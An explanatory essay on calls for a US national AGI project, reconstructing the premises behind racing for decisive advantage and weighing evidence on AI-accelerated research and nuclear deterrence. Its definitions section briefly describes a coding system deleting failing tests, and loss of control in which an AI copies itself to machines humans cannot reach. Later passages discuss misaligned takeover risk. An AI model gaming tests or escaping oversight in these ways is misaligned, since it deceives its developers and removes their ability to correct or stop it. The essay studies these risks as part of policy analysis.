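# The assumptions behind calls for a national AGI project to win decisive advantage

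## What has been proposed, and the terms needed to judge it

A national AGI project is a state-funded and state-directed programme to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) before rival states do. AGI here means AI at least as capable as the best humans across all cognitive work. The best-known official call for such a project came in November 2024, when the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC) listed it first among its annual recommendations to Congress. Private writers had made the case earlier and in more detail, and the US government has since started several AI initiatives that use some of the same language. These proposals and initiatives differ greatly in what they would have the state do.

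### The commission's recommendation

The USCC's *2024 Report to Congress* asked Congress to "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. It specifically asked Congress to give the executive branch broad authority, and the money, to sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-center companies. Congress appropriates much of the government's money a year at a time, so this authority would let an agency promise purchases far enough ahead for a company to build a data center based on those commitments. The report also asked Congress to direct the secretary of defense to give items in the "artificial intelligence ecosystem" a DX rating, which puts an order at the front of a supplier's queue.

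The commissioners named no budget or deadline. They did not say whether the work would be secret, who would own the resulting system, how anyone would make it safe, or what the United States would do with it. Commissioner Jacob Helberg's example of how a public-private partnership could speed up AI development, as ThePrint reported, was faster permits for data centers, a much smaller step than building a laboratory like Los Alamos.

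Congress created the commission in 2000 to monitor and report on the national security implications of trade with China. The twelve-member commission has a reputation for hawkish proposals, and its advice is not binding. All twelve members voted for the 2024 report, but they voted on its 32 recommendations together, so the unanimous vote is weak evidence of how strongly each member felt about AGI.

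The evidence behind the call is thin, but the chapter it came from, the USCC's *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024), gives the reasoning. The commissioners held that whichever country secures a lead in key technologies, especially those with first-mover advantages, will shift the balance of power in its favor. They judged the two countries "neck-and-neck" in a range of technologies, including batteries and biotechnology. In AI, they found the United States ahead in models, advanced chips and total computing power, so they were urging the leading country to race.

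Their definition of AGI sets two different thresholds. They described systems "as good as or better than human capabilities across all cognitive domains", and added that these "would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task". A system that only equalled the best living expert in every field would meet the first threshold but not the second. It is also unclear whether "human capabilities" means those of an average person or an expert. An official certifying the programme's success could therefore defend dates years apart, depending on which reading she chose.

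The commission did not publicly repeat the call in 2025. The USCC's *Comprehensive List of the Commission's 2025 Recommendations* (2025) has 28 items, and none of the public ones proposes an AGI programme. On AI, the commissioners focused on keeping chips from China. They wanted tracking technology on export-controlled chips and a rule that foreign customers should rent the most advanced chips through the cloud instead of buying them. They kept the language of a national race for quantum computing, where they proposed a "Quantum First" goal for 2030 and warned that a first mover's advantage could be irreversible. Item 8 only points to a classified annex on advanced technology competition with China, so outsiders cannot rule out that the annex repeats the AGI call.

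The evidence for 2026 is weaker. The USCC published its *2026 Annual Report to Congress* on 18 November, with a chapter on China's bid to control the whole AI supply chain. Radio Free Asia's *美国会对华年度报告出炉* (2026) summarises the report's 30 recommendations in Mandarin. The AI items in that summary are security assessments for Chinese open-weight models in sensitive uses, and a requirement that exporters of AI chips certify that sales to China do not crowd out American needs. The summary doesn't mention an AGI programme, so the commission probably did not repeat the call for one, although a short news report on 30 recommendations could have left it out.

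The commission's silence on the AGI proposal does not amount to a retraction. *Two Loops* (2026), a USCC staff working paper on China's open AI models, still cited the 2024 definition of AGI. Randall Schriver and Michael Kuiken, the two commissioners who discussed the proposal with Axios (2025), were chair and vice chair by the time the 2026 report came out, so the commission's attention did not shift because they had left.

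### The vocabulary

Most arguments for a national project are about *superintelligence*, which goes beyond AGI. It is AI far more capable than the best humans in nearly every cognitive domain. Chess engines already have that kind of margin in chess, where the world champion has no realistic hope of winning a match against one. A superintelligence would have a comparable margin in weapons design, persuasion, hacking and most other cognitive domains.

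AGI is usually expected to lead to superintelligence through an *intelligence explosion*, a rapid acceleration of AI progress that occurs when AI systems do the research that improves AI. A company with a system as good as its best researchers could run many thousands of copies day and night to build the next system, which would then do the same work better. How far and how fast this would go is contested, but it might make even a short *lead*, the time by which the front-runner is ahead of its closest rival, matter a great deal. If progress became ten times faster, a six-month lead would be equivalent to five years of progress at the old rate.

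A *decisive advantage* is a technological lead large enough to let its holder dominate all other states, including nuclear powers. The usual terms in the literature are "decisive strategic advantage" and "decisive military advantage". One example would be the ability to find and disable every Russian and Chinese missile before launch. The American monopoly on the atomic bomb from 1945 to 1949 was not decisive in this sense, because the Soviet Union tightened its hold on Eastern Europe during those years. A decisive advantage is therefore much more than a serious military edge, and it is worth checking which of the two an author has argued for.

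*Alignment* means getting an AI system to pursue what its developers intend. If programmers ask a coding system to make a failing program pass its tests, and it deletes the tests when it could have fixed the program, it is misaligned in a small way. The programmers can still switch it off. *Loss of control* means that humans can no longer correct or stop an AI system that acts against their intentions, for instance because it has copied itself to machines they cannot reach.

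### Aschenbrenner's Project

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, sketched a far larger undertaking in June 2024, five months before the commission reported. It appears in *The Project*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, his series of essays on the path to superintelligence. He presents his main claim as a prediction that the US government will end up in charge of AGI development whether or not anyone likes it. But he also endorses that outcome as the only sane option available.

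In his scenario, AI revenues and abilities keep jumping until some frightening demonstration, such as an AI that helps novices make bioweapons or hacks critical systems on its own, convinces officials that the technology is decisive in war. Around 2026 or 2027, officials in Washington begin to ask whether the country needs an AGI Manhattan Project. Congress appropriates trillions of dollars for chips and power. The leading companies "voluntarily" merge their efforts, a few hundred researchers move to a secure site, and the project is running by 2027 or 2028. An intelligence explosion follows in 2028 or 2029, as perhaps a hundred million AGIs automate AI research and make a decade's progress in a year. Superintelligence arrives by 2030.

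Aschenbrenner expects the government to be late and clumsy, as it was with the Manhattan Project. Enrico Fermi waited months for early research funding and received only $6,000. The American uranium committee spent much of 1941 ignoring a British finding that a bomb was inevitable, and the full-scale effort began only that December. As of December 2026, the window Aschenbrenner gave is just beginning, so it is too early to say whether his prediction was right.

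Aschenbrenner gives several reasons for wanting the state in charge, and he thinks security alone might be enough. He believes a private company cannot hold out against an all-out Chinese effort to steal its *model weights*. These are the file of numbers that makes up a trained AI system, so anyone who copies the file has the system. The company also has to protect its *algorithmic secrets*, the knowledge of how to train such a system, which an engineer can carry away in her head. He would have the researchers vetted, monitored and working inside a facility built for classified material, with the government guarding the data centers.

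Aschenbrenner also argues that a chief executive with sole command of superintelligence could overthrow the US government, and that only courts, Congress and officers who refuse illegal orders have a record of restraining such power. He worries that competing companies would all rush through the intelligence explosion, whereas a single project could "spend some of our lead" on solving alignment problems. He wants the project to beat the authoritarian powers and then enforce a nonproliferation regime. Close allies would pool their resources, as Churchill and Roosevelt did for nuclear weapons in the Quebec Agreement. Other countries would get a share of the peaceful benefits if they gave up their own superintelligence projects.

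*Racing* means letting the aim of being first govern decisions about speed and safety. In the chapter's best illustration of this, Aschenbrenner imagines officials whose alignment measurements look ambiguous. They are considering a three-month delay to the next training run when they learn that China has stolen the weights and is pressing ahead. He does not say what they should do, and he admits he is not confident a government would handle the situation competently.

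Aschenbrenner argues almost entirely by comparing a government project with superintelligence built by startups. The comparison is strong if you grant that someone is about to build superintelligence in America, but it is much weaker against the view that governments could hold the companies back. He discusses that option in a few lines, saying that regulation may suit a world of slower progress but doubting that it could cope with an intelligence explosion.

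### Hammond's project for safety

The Manhattan Project label has also been used for a proposal with a nearly opposite aim. In May 2023 the economist Samuel Hammond published an essay in Politico, *We Need a Manhattan Project for AI Safety*. He wanted the government to bring together the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind to disclose their plans in confidence, agree on shared safety protocols and reduce the arms race among them. He also wanted government-owned data centers, cut off from outside networks, where researchers could work on powerful systems without the risk of those systems escaping onto the internet.

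Hammond wants to copy the Manhattan Project's concentration of talent and its secure sites, while the commissioners want to copy its race to be first. Both proposals would cost public money and involve the leading companies, so a senator could easily vote for one thinking it was the other. The key question is whether the programme's managers would define success as arriving first or as understanding how to keep such systems safe.

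### Four things a proposal may mean

The wartime Manhattan Project combined several kinds of state power, and a modern proposal may include only some of them. *Funding* is the mildest. The government pays for research or promises to buy the resulting products, and the companies otherwise operate much as before. *Priority access* directs chips, electricity or building permits to the favoured work first, so others wait longer for them. The USCC's two specific requests amount only to funding and priority access. Under them, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic could remain rivals, each keeping its own model weights on its own servers.

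*Merging the companies' work* is a much bigger step. It pools their researchers and computing power and ends the race among them, but it also leaves one target for spies and one group deciding how much caution is enough. Aschenbrenner's Project requires a merger but not *state ownership*, the last of the four, in which the government holds the weights and employs the staff. He says literal nationalization is possible, but he expects something closer to the Pentagon's dealings with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, or a joint venture of cloud providers, AI companies and the government. He remarks that his version would give private companies an unusually large role for a weapon of mass destruction, since the United States never lets contractors possess a finished nuclear weapon.

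The distinction matters because supporters tend to claim benefits that only the stronger forms would provide. Multiyear contracts and priority access to chips do not by themselves create a sound chain of command or prevent espionage. If a proposal offers only funding and priority access, supporters have to justify it on the grounds that it would speed up development.

### What exists by the end of 2026

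President Trump launched the Genesis Mission by executive order in November 2025, and in the order he compared its urgency and ambition to those of the Manhattan Project. He told the Department of Energy to build a scientific platform that combines federal datasets with the national laboratories' supercomputers, so that researchers can train scientific models and use AI agents to test hypotheses and automate experiments. The state funds and directs the project, but its goal is not AGI, although some of the infrastructure could serve an AGI programme later.

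The White House accord of September 2026, by contrast, does concern superintelligence, and its signatories include most of the companies that a merger would have to bring in: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. But they agreed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee rather than a merger, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The accord is voluntary, no court can enforce it, and it gives the government no say over what the companies build. If it changes their pace at all, it would presumably slow them down.

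Trump said at the time that he would name someone to oversee the accord. On 4 October he chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a "Super Intelligence Force" (Gizmodo, *Trump Names National Intelligence Director as New 'Super Intelligence' Czar*, 2026). This is the hardest of the three initiatives to classify, because a force under an intelligence chief could become several different things. But naming a force and appointing its leader does not establish a programme to build anything, and on present evidence none of the three initiatives is a state-directed race to AGI. A shift towards one would show up first in budgets and contracts, for example as an appropriation for frontier training runs, or in a federal official gaining the authority to tell the companies what to train.

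## The argument written out as premises

The USCC's recommendation is a request, so judging it means checking whether the claims that would make it sensible are true. The commissioners wrote down only a few of those claims. We can find the rest by taking each step between signing the first contract and benefiting from the result, supposing it goes wrong, and asking whether the programme would still have been worth starting. If it would not, or if the case for starting it would be much weaker, the argument assumes that this step goes right.

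The commissioners' goal of "racing to and acquiring" AGI depends on premises they did not state. Racing makes sense only if someone else might arrive first and coming second is much worse than coming first. Acquiring AGI means being able to use it, so the system has to do what its owners want. Acquiring it is also worth far less if a spy soon copies the weights. The commissioners did state that the aim is American leadership, and that contracts and priority orders would advance it at the necessary pace and scale. In the chapter behind the recommendation, the USCC added that Chinese technological progress could weaken deterrence in the Pacific.

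If AGI is not feasible soon, there is nothing to race for, so grant that it is. The argument then has ten premises:

1. *Being first brings a decisive advantage.* Aschenbrenner asserts this outright. Commissioner Jacob Helberg made a weaker claim to Martina and Tong (2024), who were reporting for Reuters: countries that are first to exploit rapid technological change can often shift the balance of power. The first country to exploit a technology need not be the one that invented it.
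2. *A national project gets there sooner than the companies would by themselves.* The commissioners imply this by asking for money and priority. In Axios' *U.S.-China commission pushes race to AGI* (2025), Commissioner Michael Kuiken offered a precedent, saying that the Apollo program and the Manhattan Project also worked through contracts with industry.
3. *The project can keep its work from rivals.* This is one of Aschenbrenner's main reasons for wanting the government in charge. The commissioners only imply it.
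4. *Researchers can solve alignment in time.* Aschenbrenner's plan depends on this. The commissioners' recommendation does too, though they don't mention alignment in it.
5. *The leader will spend its lead on safety.* Aschenbrenner asserts that a single project could do this, which falls short of saying that it would. The commissioners are silent.
6. *State control keeps the system controllable.* Aschenbrenner expects existing institutions to restrain the people who give the orders. It is a further assumption that the system will follow them.
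7. *Rivals will let the project finish.* The commissioners imply this, and so does Aschenbrenner's timetable.
8. *The winner will use its power well.* Kuiken comes close to asserting this when he says he would take American democracy over the Chinese government any day. Aschenbrenner trusts the constitutional system to see to it.
9. *A rival's victory is worse than the risk that racing adds.* Aschenbrenner thinks the survival of the free world is at stake. Commissioner Randall Schriver said that complacency while China surged ahead would worry him more than a lack of regulation.
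10. *There is no better third option.* Aschenbrenner asserts this when he calls a government project the only sane course. The commissioners imply it, since they don't compare their project with any alternative.

It is easy to defend one of these premises when asked about another. When Axios asked Kuiken how he had factored in the concern that humans could lose control of AGI, he replied that he would rather the US government had the capability than the Chinese government. His reply addressed who should own AGI, but not whether its owners could control it. He did add that the country would have to confront risks along the way.

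### Two shorter reconstructions

Critics of racing have published versions of the argument with far fewer assumptions, mostly about what would motivate a state to start racing. The ten premises also cover what has to go right afterwards.

*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) lists four assumptions: AGI is technically feasible soon; a state that successfully controls AGI while its competitors do not gains a decisive advantage; a nation's security and prosperity depend crucially on who gets that advantage; and some other actor is already racing or is likely to. It also sets out three supporting arguments that proponents use. The first is that if aligned AGI would cure diseases and make people richer, it is better to have it earlier. The second is that an intelligence explosion would bring both AGI and a decisive advantage closer. The third is that slowing AI down might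 also slow alignment, because alignment research may depend on more capable systems, both to study and to use as researchers. This third argument is probably the most useful to a proponent, because it challenges the usual assumption that delay improves safety.

In the assumption about decisive advantage, the phrase "successfully controls AGI while its competitors do not" already covers secrecy, alignment and control, which are separate items in the longer list. The assumption that a rival is racing is not listed separately among the ten but is implicit in the ninth. If no rival is racing, the alternative to an American project may be that nobody builds AGI for some years, and in that case fear of a rival's victory is a poor reason to accept extra danger.

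Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum consider only the case for racing from national self-interest, which requires only that the winner use its power well towards its own citizens. They leave out the moral case because it would also have to show that the rest of the world is better off. Kuiken's appeal to American democracy could be either kind of argument, and a senator should ask him which he meant.

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, use only two assumptions. The first is that superintelligence would give the first state to develop it a decisive military advantage. They think this would take a very sudden jump in military capability and a way to defeat a nuclear deterrent. The second is that states are rational, know what superintelligence could do, and put their own survival first. They write about superintelligence rather than AGI because a country might benefit from spreading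 AGI through its economy even if it didn't build it first.

They then grant both assumptions and work out what follows. A well-informed Chinese government would see an American project as a threat to its existence and so have reason to steal the results or attack the data centers. A system able to defeat every army would also endanger the United States if it escaped control, and a sudden jump in capability would leave little time to develop controls. If the system did stay under control, the few people commanding it would have the same overwhelming advantage over their fellow citizens. So the more confident you are that being first is decisive, the more you should doubt that rivals will wait, that the system will stay controllable and that the winner will behave well.

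A critic who argues this way doesn't have to settle how powerful AI will become. But Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely loss of control is. In this part of their argument, they show that the dangers grow with the advantage to be won, and a proponent can accept that and still think the advantage is worth the risk. She can also claim only that AI gives a large military edge, not a decisive one, but then she is defending a different policy. Katzke and Futerman describe a general technological lead over China as the dominant aim in American politics, and they point out that the United States can pursue that lead without racing to superintelligence.

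### The evidence that China is racing

On the day the USCC released its report, Helberg told Reuters that "China is racing towards AGI". The freelance journalist Garrison Lovely responded the same day with *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race*, published in his newsletter, Obsolete. He found no evidence for Helberg's claim in the report. By his count, its 793 pages mention AGI only a handful of times, always in passages recommending that the United States race to build it. Lovely asked why the commissioners had left out solid evidence if they had it, though he did not claim that China wasn't racing.

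Lovely's evidence about China's actual aims is weaker. He relied heavily on a 2017 plan in which China's State Council set the goal of leading the world in AI by 2030, with an industry worth a trillion yuan. Lovely put that at about $190 billion in 2024 money, against a forecast world market of $827 billion, and concluded that this was normal industrial ambition. That seems right for 2017, but the plan predates ChatGPT by five years, so it is weak evidence of what Chinese leaders wanted in 2024. Lovely also caught the commission in embarrassing errors, including references to a "ChatGPT-3" that never existed and a description of OpenAI as "a closed model". These errors suggest a careless draft, but they don't show that the commission was wrong about AGI's importance.

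The commissioners may have had evidence they couldn't publish. They received classified briefings in 2024, and the USCC puts some of what it learns from such briefings in a classified annex. Members of Congress could ask whether the annex supports Helberg. Everyone else has to rely on public evidence, and most of what has appeared since favours Lovely. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argued in 2025 that no AGI race was under way, because governments were investing relatively little in frontier systems, researchers still moved between countries, and many leading models had downloadable weights. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, still find that China does not appear bent on racing to superintelligence, though the two papers share two authors and so are not fully independent. Stronger evidence comes from the USCC itself, whose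 staff in March 2026 described a Chinese strategy of deploying open models across the country's factories and collecting the data, an approach that depends less and less on advanced chips. A government could follow that strategy without trying to build AGI first, although it could also run a secret AGI programme alongside it.

Helberg had not replied to Lovely's request for comment, and no commissioner seems to have answered the criticism publicly since. The reasons they gave elsewhere are fairly general. In *Opening Statement of Robin Cleveland, Chairman* (2024), the commission's chairman said that progress in AI, semiconductors, quantum technologies and biotechnology would define economic opportunity and security power for any country. She did not mention AGI, though it was the subject of the first recommendation, and her reason supports export controls just as well as a race.

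Kuiken, who had proposed the AGI project to his colleagues, had a better argument. He told Axios that he had urged them to assume China's progress could surprise them at any time, and not to rely on the intelligence agencies to announce that China was further ahead than anyone thought. His argument doesn't depend on China racing now. If the stakes are high enough and the warning might come too late, starting early is a kind of insurance.

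No discovery about China could count against this argument. Chinese officials could also use it about the United States, and with better evidence, since an American commission had publicly called for a race. Lovely drew a comparison with the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, when American politicians used a supposed Soviet lead to justify a military buildup. The Soviet Union turned out to have four intercontinental missiles, while the United States had dozens. Better intelligence would be a cheaper response to the fear of surprise. The commissioners asked for an assessment of how well the agencies could detect Chinese preparations for war, but they did not include a similar assessment for AGI among their ten key recommendations.

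Lovely later added a comment by the pseudonymous writer Gwern, who asked what the United States would do after winning. If it had AGI a year before China, it could sabotage the Chinese programmes, threaten air strikes, sell China a licence, or enjoy a year of rapid growth until China caught up. If American leaders are unwilling to take the drastic options, their lead runs out. So the premise that the winner will use its power well also assumes that it will be willing to use that power at all.

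### Multiplying the premises

Suppose each of the ten premises is 90% likely to be true, and that they are independent, meaning that whether one is true doesn't change how likely the others are. The chance that the first two both hold is 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%. The chance falls to 59% for the first five and 35% for all ten. If each premise is 80% likely, the chance that all ten hold is 11%. To be 50% confident in the whole argument, you would need about 93% confidence in each premise.

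Multiplying the premises' probabilities is a good warning to anyone who finds each step plausible and concludes that the whole plan will probably work, but it is a bad way to estimate the plan's chances. The result depends on how finely someone has divided the argument. Assigning 90% to each of Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's four assumptions gives 66%, while doing the same with Katzke and Futerman's two gives 81%, even though a shorter list doesn't make a national AGI project any safer. A proponent could also use the method to make an international treaty look unlikely to work, since a treaty needs rivals to sign, inspectors to catch cheating and governments to punish it.

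The premises are not independent, so if each of the ten is 90% likely, the chance that all of them hold could be anything from 0% to 90%. It is 90% if they all fail in the same tenth of possible futures, and 0% if each fails in a different tenth, because then one premise fails in every future.

Some of the premises tend to be true or false together. A competent government would be better at keeping secrets, using its lead carefully and restraining its own officials. Suppose the government is equally likely to be competent or incompetent, and each premise is 98% likely to hold in the first case and 82% likely in the second. Each premise is still 90% likely on average, but the chance that all ten hold rises from 35% to about 48%.

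Other premises make each other less likely, as Katzke and Futerman found with decisive advantage and the patience of rivals. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum similarly note that if a takeover by misaligned AI is unrealistic, catastrophic misuse may be more likely, because a perfectly obedient system would also obey a tyrant. Each premise should therefore be judged by how likely it is if the earlier ones are true. Someone who has accepted that AGI would let America disarm China should estimate how patient China would be when facing that threat, rather than rely on how patient it has been about American chatbots.

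Several premises are also matters of degree. A thief might steal last night's version of a system or one that is a year out of date. A yes-or-no premise about secrecy treats both as failures, although losing the older version might leave most of the American lead intact. The ninth and tenth premises are comparisons of value, so a percentage attached to them measures confidence in a judgment more than the chance of an event.

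Finally, the 35% is only the chance that everything goes right, and the other outcomes matter too. If China steals the weights, the United States still has AGI, but so does China. If alignment fails, the result could be far worse than having had no project. As an illustration with made-up numbers, suppose complete success is worth 100 and no project is worth 0. Suppose also that the project has a 35% chance of complete success, a 60% chance of a partial failure worth 20, and a 5% chance of a catastrophe worth −1,000. Its expected value, the average of these outcomes weighted by their chances, is 35 + 12 − 50, or −3. If the chance of catastrophe is instead 2% and the chance of partial failure is 63%, the expected value rises to about +28, even though the chance of complete success is still 35%.

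## Would the first state to build AGI gain a decisive advantage?

Racing to AGI makes sense only if the winner gains something the runner-up can't soon have too. Proponents think the winner would gain the power to dominate every other state, including those with nuclear weapons. Evidence from 2026 makes it plausible that AI will speed up AI research and widen a leader's few-month lead over a rival. It is much harder to see how the leader would use that lead to disarm a nuclear power before the rival caught up.

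### From automated research to a disarmed rival

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum outline the reasoning for a decisive advantage. On this reasoning, AGI would automate most labour, and large groups of AGI systems would then speed up science and economic growth and help the government make better decisions. The leading state's economy and technology would pull so far ahead that it would also gain military superiority.

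An American project's path to decisive advantage might begin with an intelligence explosion, in which copies of an AGI take over a laboratory's research and build a superintelligence within a year or two, while the laboratory's Chinese rivals have something like its previous model. The government would set the superintelligence to work on sensors, interceptors, drones and hacking, and automated factories would build what it designed. Eventually the president could threaten China without fearing retaliation against American cities.

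Building AGI first might not give a state a decisive advantage, for several reasons. AI could double the speed of research without causing further acceleration, or research could advance quickly while manufacturing did not. The leading state could also build the best army in history and still fear a rival's missiles. The United States could already defeat North Korea's army, but North Korea's few dozen nuclear warheads make an invasion extremely dangerous.

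According to Katzke and Futerman, a decisive advantage requires a way to defeat nuclear retaliation and, because military advantage is relative, a sudden leap in military capability. Suppose AI makes American forces 5% more effective every month, and China follows the same path six months behind. American forces would then be about a third more effective than China's at any given time. That's a serious edge but nowhere near dominance, and China would reach today's American level in six months. For a six-month lead to be decisive, most of the change has to happen within those six months.

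Katzke and Futerman allow that gradual progress could also be decisive if one state developed superintelligence unimpeded, but they think this unlikely. A proponent of a national project could reply that export controls are meant to bring about nearly that situation by leaving China with too few chips to follow. That argument is reasonable, but it supports export controls, which the United States can have without a national AGI project.

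### Evidence that AI is speeding up AI research

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's engineers credited Claude with making them about four times as productive. Anthropic also compared Claude's research decisions with those of its human researchers. Claude Mythos Preview did better than the humans 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for models released in 2025. The gains look smaller outside Anthropic. In a 2026 survey by METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, technical workers reported becoming 1.4 to 2 times as productive.

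These are mostly people's impressions of their own work, which can be badly wrong. In 2025, METR measured the productivity of experienced software developers and found that AI had slowed them down. The tools have improved a great deal since then, so the upward trend is probably real, but the fourfold figure is very doubtful. Cunningham and his co-authors, most of them economists, think it is very likely too high.

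One analysis tests whether AI progress could keep accelerating with no extra researchers or chips by multiplying three numbers: how strongly algorithms respond to research effort, how strongly research effort responds to more capable AI, and how strongly capability responds to better algorithms. If the product is above one, each improvement makes progress faster, but if it is below one, progress slows unless the company developing the AI adds researchers or chips.

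They set the response of algorithms to effort at 1, because research effort and algorithmic efficiency have each roughly tripled every year. They set the response of capability to algorithms at 6.5, measuring capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into a single score. Each extra point on the index would then have to raise research productivity by about 15% (1/6.5 ≈ 0.15). Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so switching to the newer model would have to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive.

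The actual figure seems to be lower. Opus 4.8 is 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI helped engineers at all. A fourfold gain in engineers' productivity over 16 points is about 9% a point. Reaching the threshold would have required a roughly ninefold gain. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that AI progress is not yet accelerating by itself, although the feedback is getting stronger.

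The gap between 9% and the 15% threshold is uncertain because it depends on a 2024 estimate that algorithmic efficiency triples each year. The same paper also lists a 2026 estimate of tenfold a year. Changing only that number in the formula lowers the threshold to about 7%, which the 9% figure exceeds. But research effort may also be growing faster than the formula assumes, which would raise the threshold again. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power going to internal coding systems had grown a hundredfold in six months. The calculation shows which numbers matter, but it can't establish whether the actual figure is above the threshold.

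A shortage of chips could also slow the process. In 2024 about 90% of OpenAI's research computing power went to experiments and 10% to final training runs. A hundred thousand automated researchers would have to wait for the same machines to test their ideas. Some improvements also have a limit. If a piece of code already gets 50% of the possible performance from a chip, better code can at most double it. A chip shortage would make a sudden leap less likely, but it would also favour the United States, which has the most chips.

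### How fast the loop can turn

In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord (2026) examines how long each cycle takes in the feedback loop where an AI system helps build a better one. He calls this the generation time. It can be a few seconds when an AI rewrites the software around it. It is months when the AI helps design the next large training run, and it could be decades for a successor to the machines that print advanced chips.

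In some economic models of AI progress, capability reaches infinity by a definite date. Ord shows that this can happen only if the generation time, meaning the time each improvement takes, shrinks towards zero quickly enough. If the first improvement takes twelve months, the next six, the next three, and so on, infinitely many improvements fit into two years. But if no improvement can take less than a month, only five fit. Ord thinks such a minimum is very likely, because the improvement loops that take seconds change only a small part of what makes an AI system good at research.

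Ord finds an explosion in phases most plausible. Progress speeds up as AI takes over the research, settles into steady but very fast growth once the generation time can't fall any further, and then levels off. This is still alarming, and Ord expects a faster loop to widen the gap between a leader and a rival a few months behind. A year or two of very fast growth might therefore be enough for the leap that Katzke and Futerman describe, at least for the research, without growth going to infinity.

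Ord also warns that measurements over a limited period can neither confirm nor rule out an explosion, because the outcome depends on how the loop behaves later. Officials may therefore wait too long for proof that an explosion has begun, or start a race after a few months of rising growth rates that don't lead to one.

### What a lead of a few months is worth

Suppose the rival follows the same path as the leader, L months behind, and capability doubles every D months. The leader's capability is then 2^(L/D) times the rival's, which is how much the leader has improved over the last L months. If progress accelerates and D shrinks, the same lead in months becomes a larger lead in capability.

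| Lead | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 2 months | Doubling every month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 2 | 4 | 16 |
| 8 months | 4 | 16 | 256 |
| 12 months | 8 | 64 | 4,096 |

If capability doubles every four months, a four-month lead makes the leader twice as capable as its rival. If the doubling time falls to one month, the same lead makes it sixteen times as capable. Becoming a hundred times as capable would take a lead of about 27 months at the slower pace, but less than seven at the faster one. This effect of acceleration is the best reason to take a short lead seriously, and much of the case for racing therefore depends on it.

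The advantage may not last, though. If the leader's progress levels off, as Ord expects it eventually will, the rival will keep catching up. A sixteenfold advantage would halve each month and be gone after four months, so the leader would have to use it decisively before then. If someone stole the model weights, the advantage could end much sooner.

The ratio also depends on how we measure capability. Ord gives the example of chess programs, which have improved at a roughly steady rate on the usual Elo rating scale. But Elo is logarithmic, so their odds of beating a player of fixed strength have grown exponentially. Both descriptions are correct, so "sixteen times as capable" has no definite meaning unless we specify the measure.

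People who talk about AI capability doubling often have METR's time horizon in mind. It measures the length of tasks that an AI system can complete with a 50% success rate, based on how long those tasks take a skilled person. A leader with sixteen times its rival's time horizon might have AI that can handle 32-hour programming jobs, while the rival's AI handles two-hour ones. This would help a lot with writing software, but it wouldn't give the leader sixteen times as many missiles or a new way to find submarines.

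Ord compares the time horizon to an engineer's measure of how long a machine runs before it fails. A system that never made a mistake on the kind of task METR uses would have an infinite time horizon. It could still be poor at learning from a few examples or having original ideas, and another system might do the same tasks with far less computing power.

Military power also depends on thresholds that ratios don't capture. The American monopoly on the atomic bomb was the most lopsided ratio possible, yet it was not decisive. But a modest lead in code-breaking could matter a great deal if it were just enough to read the other side's orders.

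### From better ideas to more powerful armed forces

If AI changes the world gradually, building it first may matter less than using it well. Katzke and Futerman cite a 2023 article by Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe, who examined electricity and AI as general-purpose technologies that transform armed forces. Electricity strengthened armies over several decades, mostly through factories, shipyards and radios, and it benefited the countries that had the engineers and industry to use it. If AI spreads in a similar way, Katzke and Futerman expect other states to keep up by developing and adopting their own systems. In 2026, the USCC's staff attributed to China a strategy of putting open models into factories across the country, which would be a sensible way to compete under these conditions.

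Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2026 survey of more than 5,000 executives, nine in ten of whom said AI had had no effect on their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected it to raise productivity by only 1.4% over the next three. The survey shows that powerful models can exist for years before most of the economy changes, but it is weak evidence about a factory that AGI runs, because these are ordinary firms using AI that falls well short of AGI.

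Stanford political scientist James Fearon makes a similar point about weapons in a chapter of Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), published by RAND. Even if AGI produced a brilliant idea for making drone swarms work, people would still have to build the factories and set up the production lines, and the armed forces would then have to learn how to use the drones. This would take thousands of small decisions, many involving people who want different things and don't tell each other everything they know.

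AGI would probably speed up the paperwork by making many of those decisions itself, but it is less likely to speed up pouring concrete or launching satellites. Unless the leader's factories also speed up, being a few months ahead in software would put it only a few months ahead in hardware. Suppose a fleet of submarine-hunting drones takes three years to build from a finished design. A rival with equally good factories that finishes an equally good design four months after the leader will have its fleet four months later. To extend its lead, the leader would have to automate its industry as well as its research, or sabotage the rival's programme while it was still ahead.

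AI may also improve very unevenly. Cunningham and colleagues think progress is more likely to accelerate at first in tasks where answers are easy to check, such as programming, mathematics and games. Progress could be slow in messier work. Hacking is largely programming, and an AI can practise it on copies of real systems and see immediately whether it has broken in. It would have far fewer chances to practise tracking a submarine across the Pacific. If AI does bring a sudden leap in military capability, cyberattack is a likely area for it.

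### Could superintelligence defeat a nuclear deterrent?

Nuclear powers deter attack by ensuring that enough of their weapons would survive one to destroy the attacker's cities. They hide some missiles on submarines and move others around on trucks. Rendall and colleagues report the fear that AI could find and destroy these submarines and mobile launchers, or build a missile defence that lets nothing through. The fear has some basis. Submarines are safe because their traces are faint and the ocean is noisy, and AI is good at extracting faint signals from noise. A superintelligence with enough sensors might find submarines far better than any navy can today.

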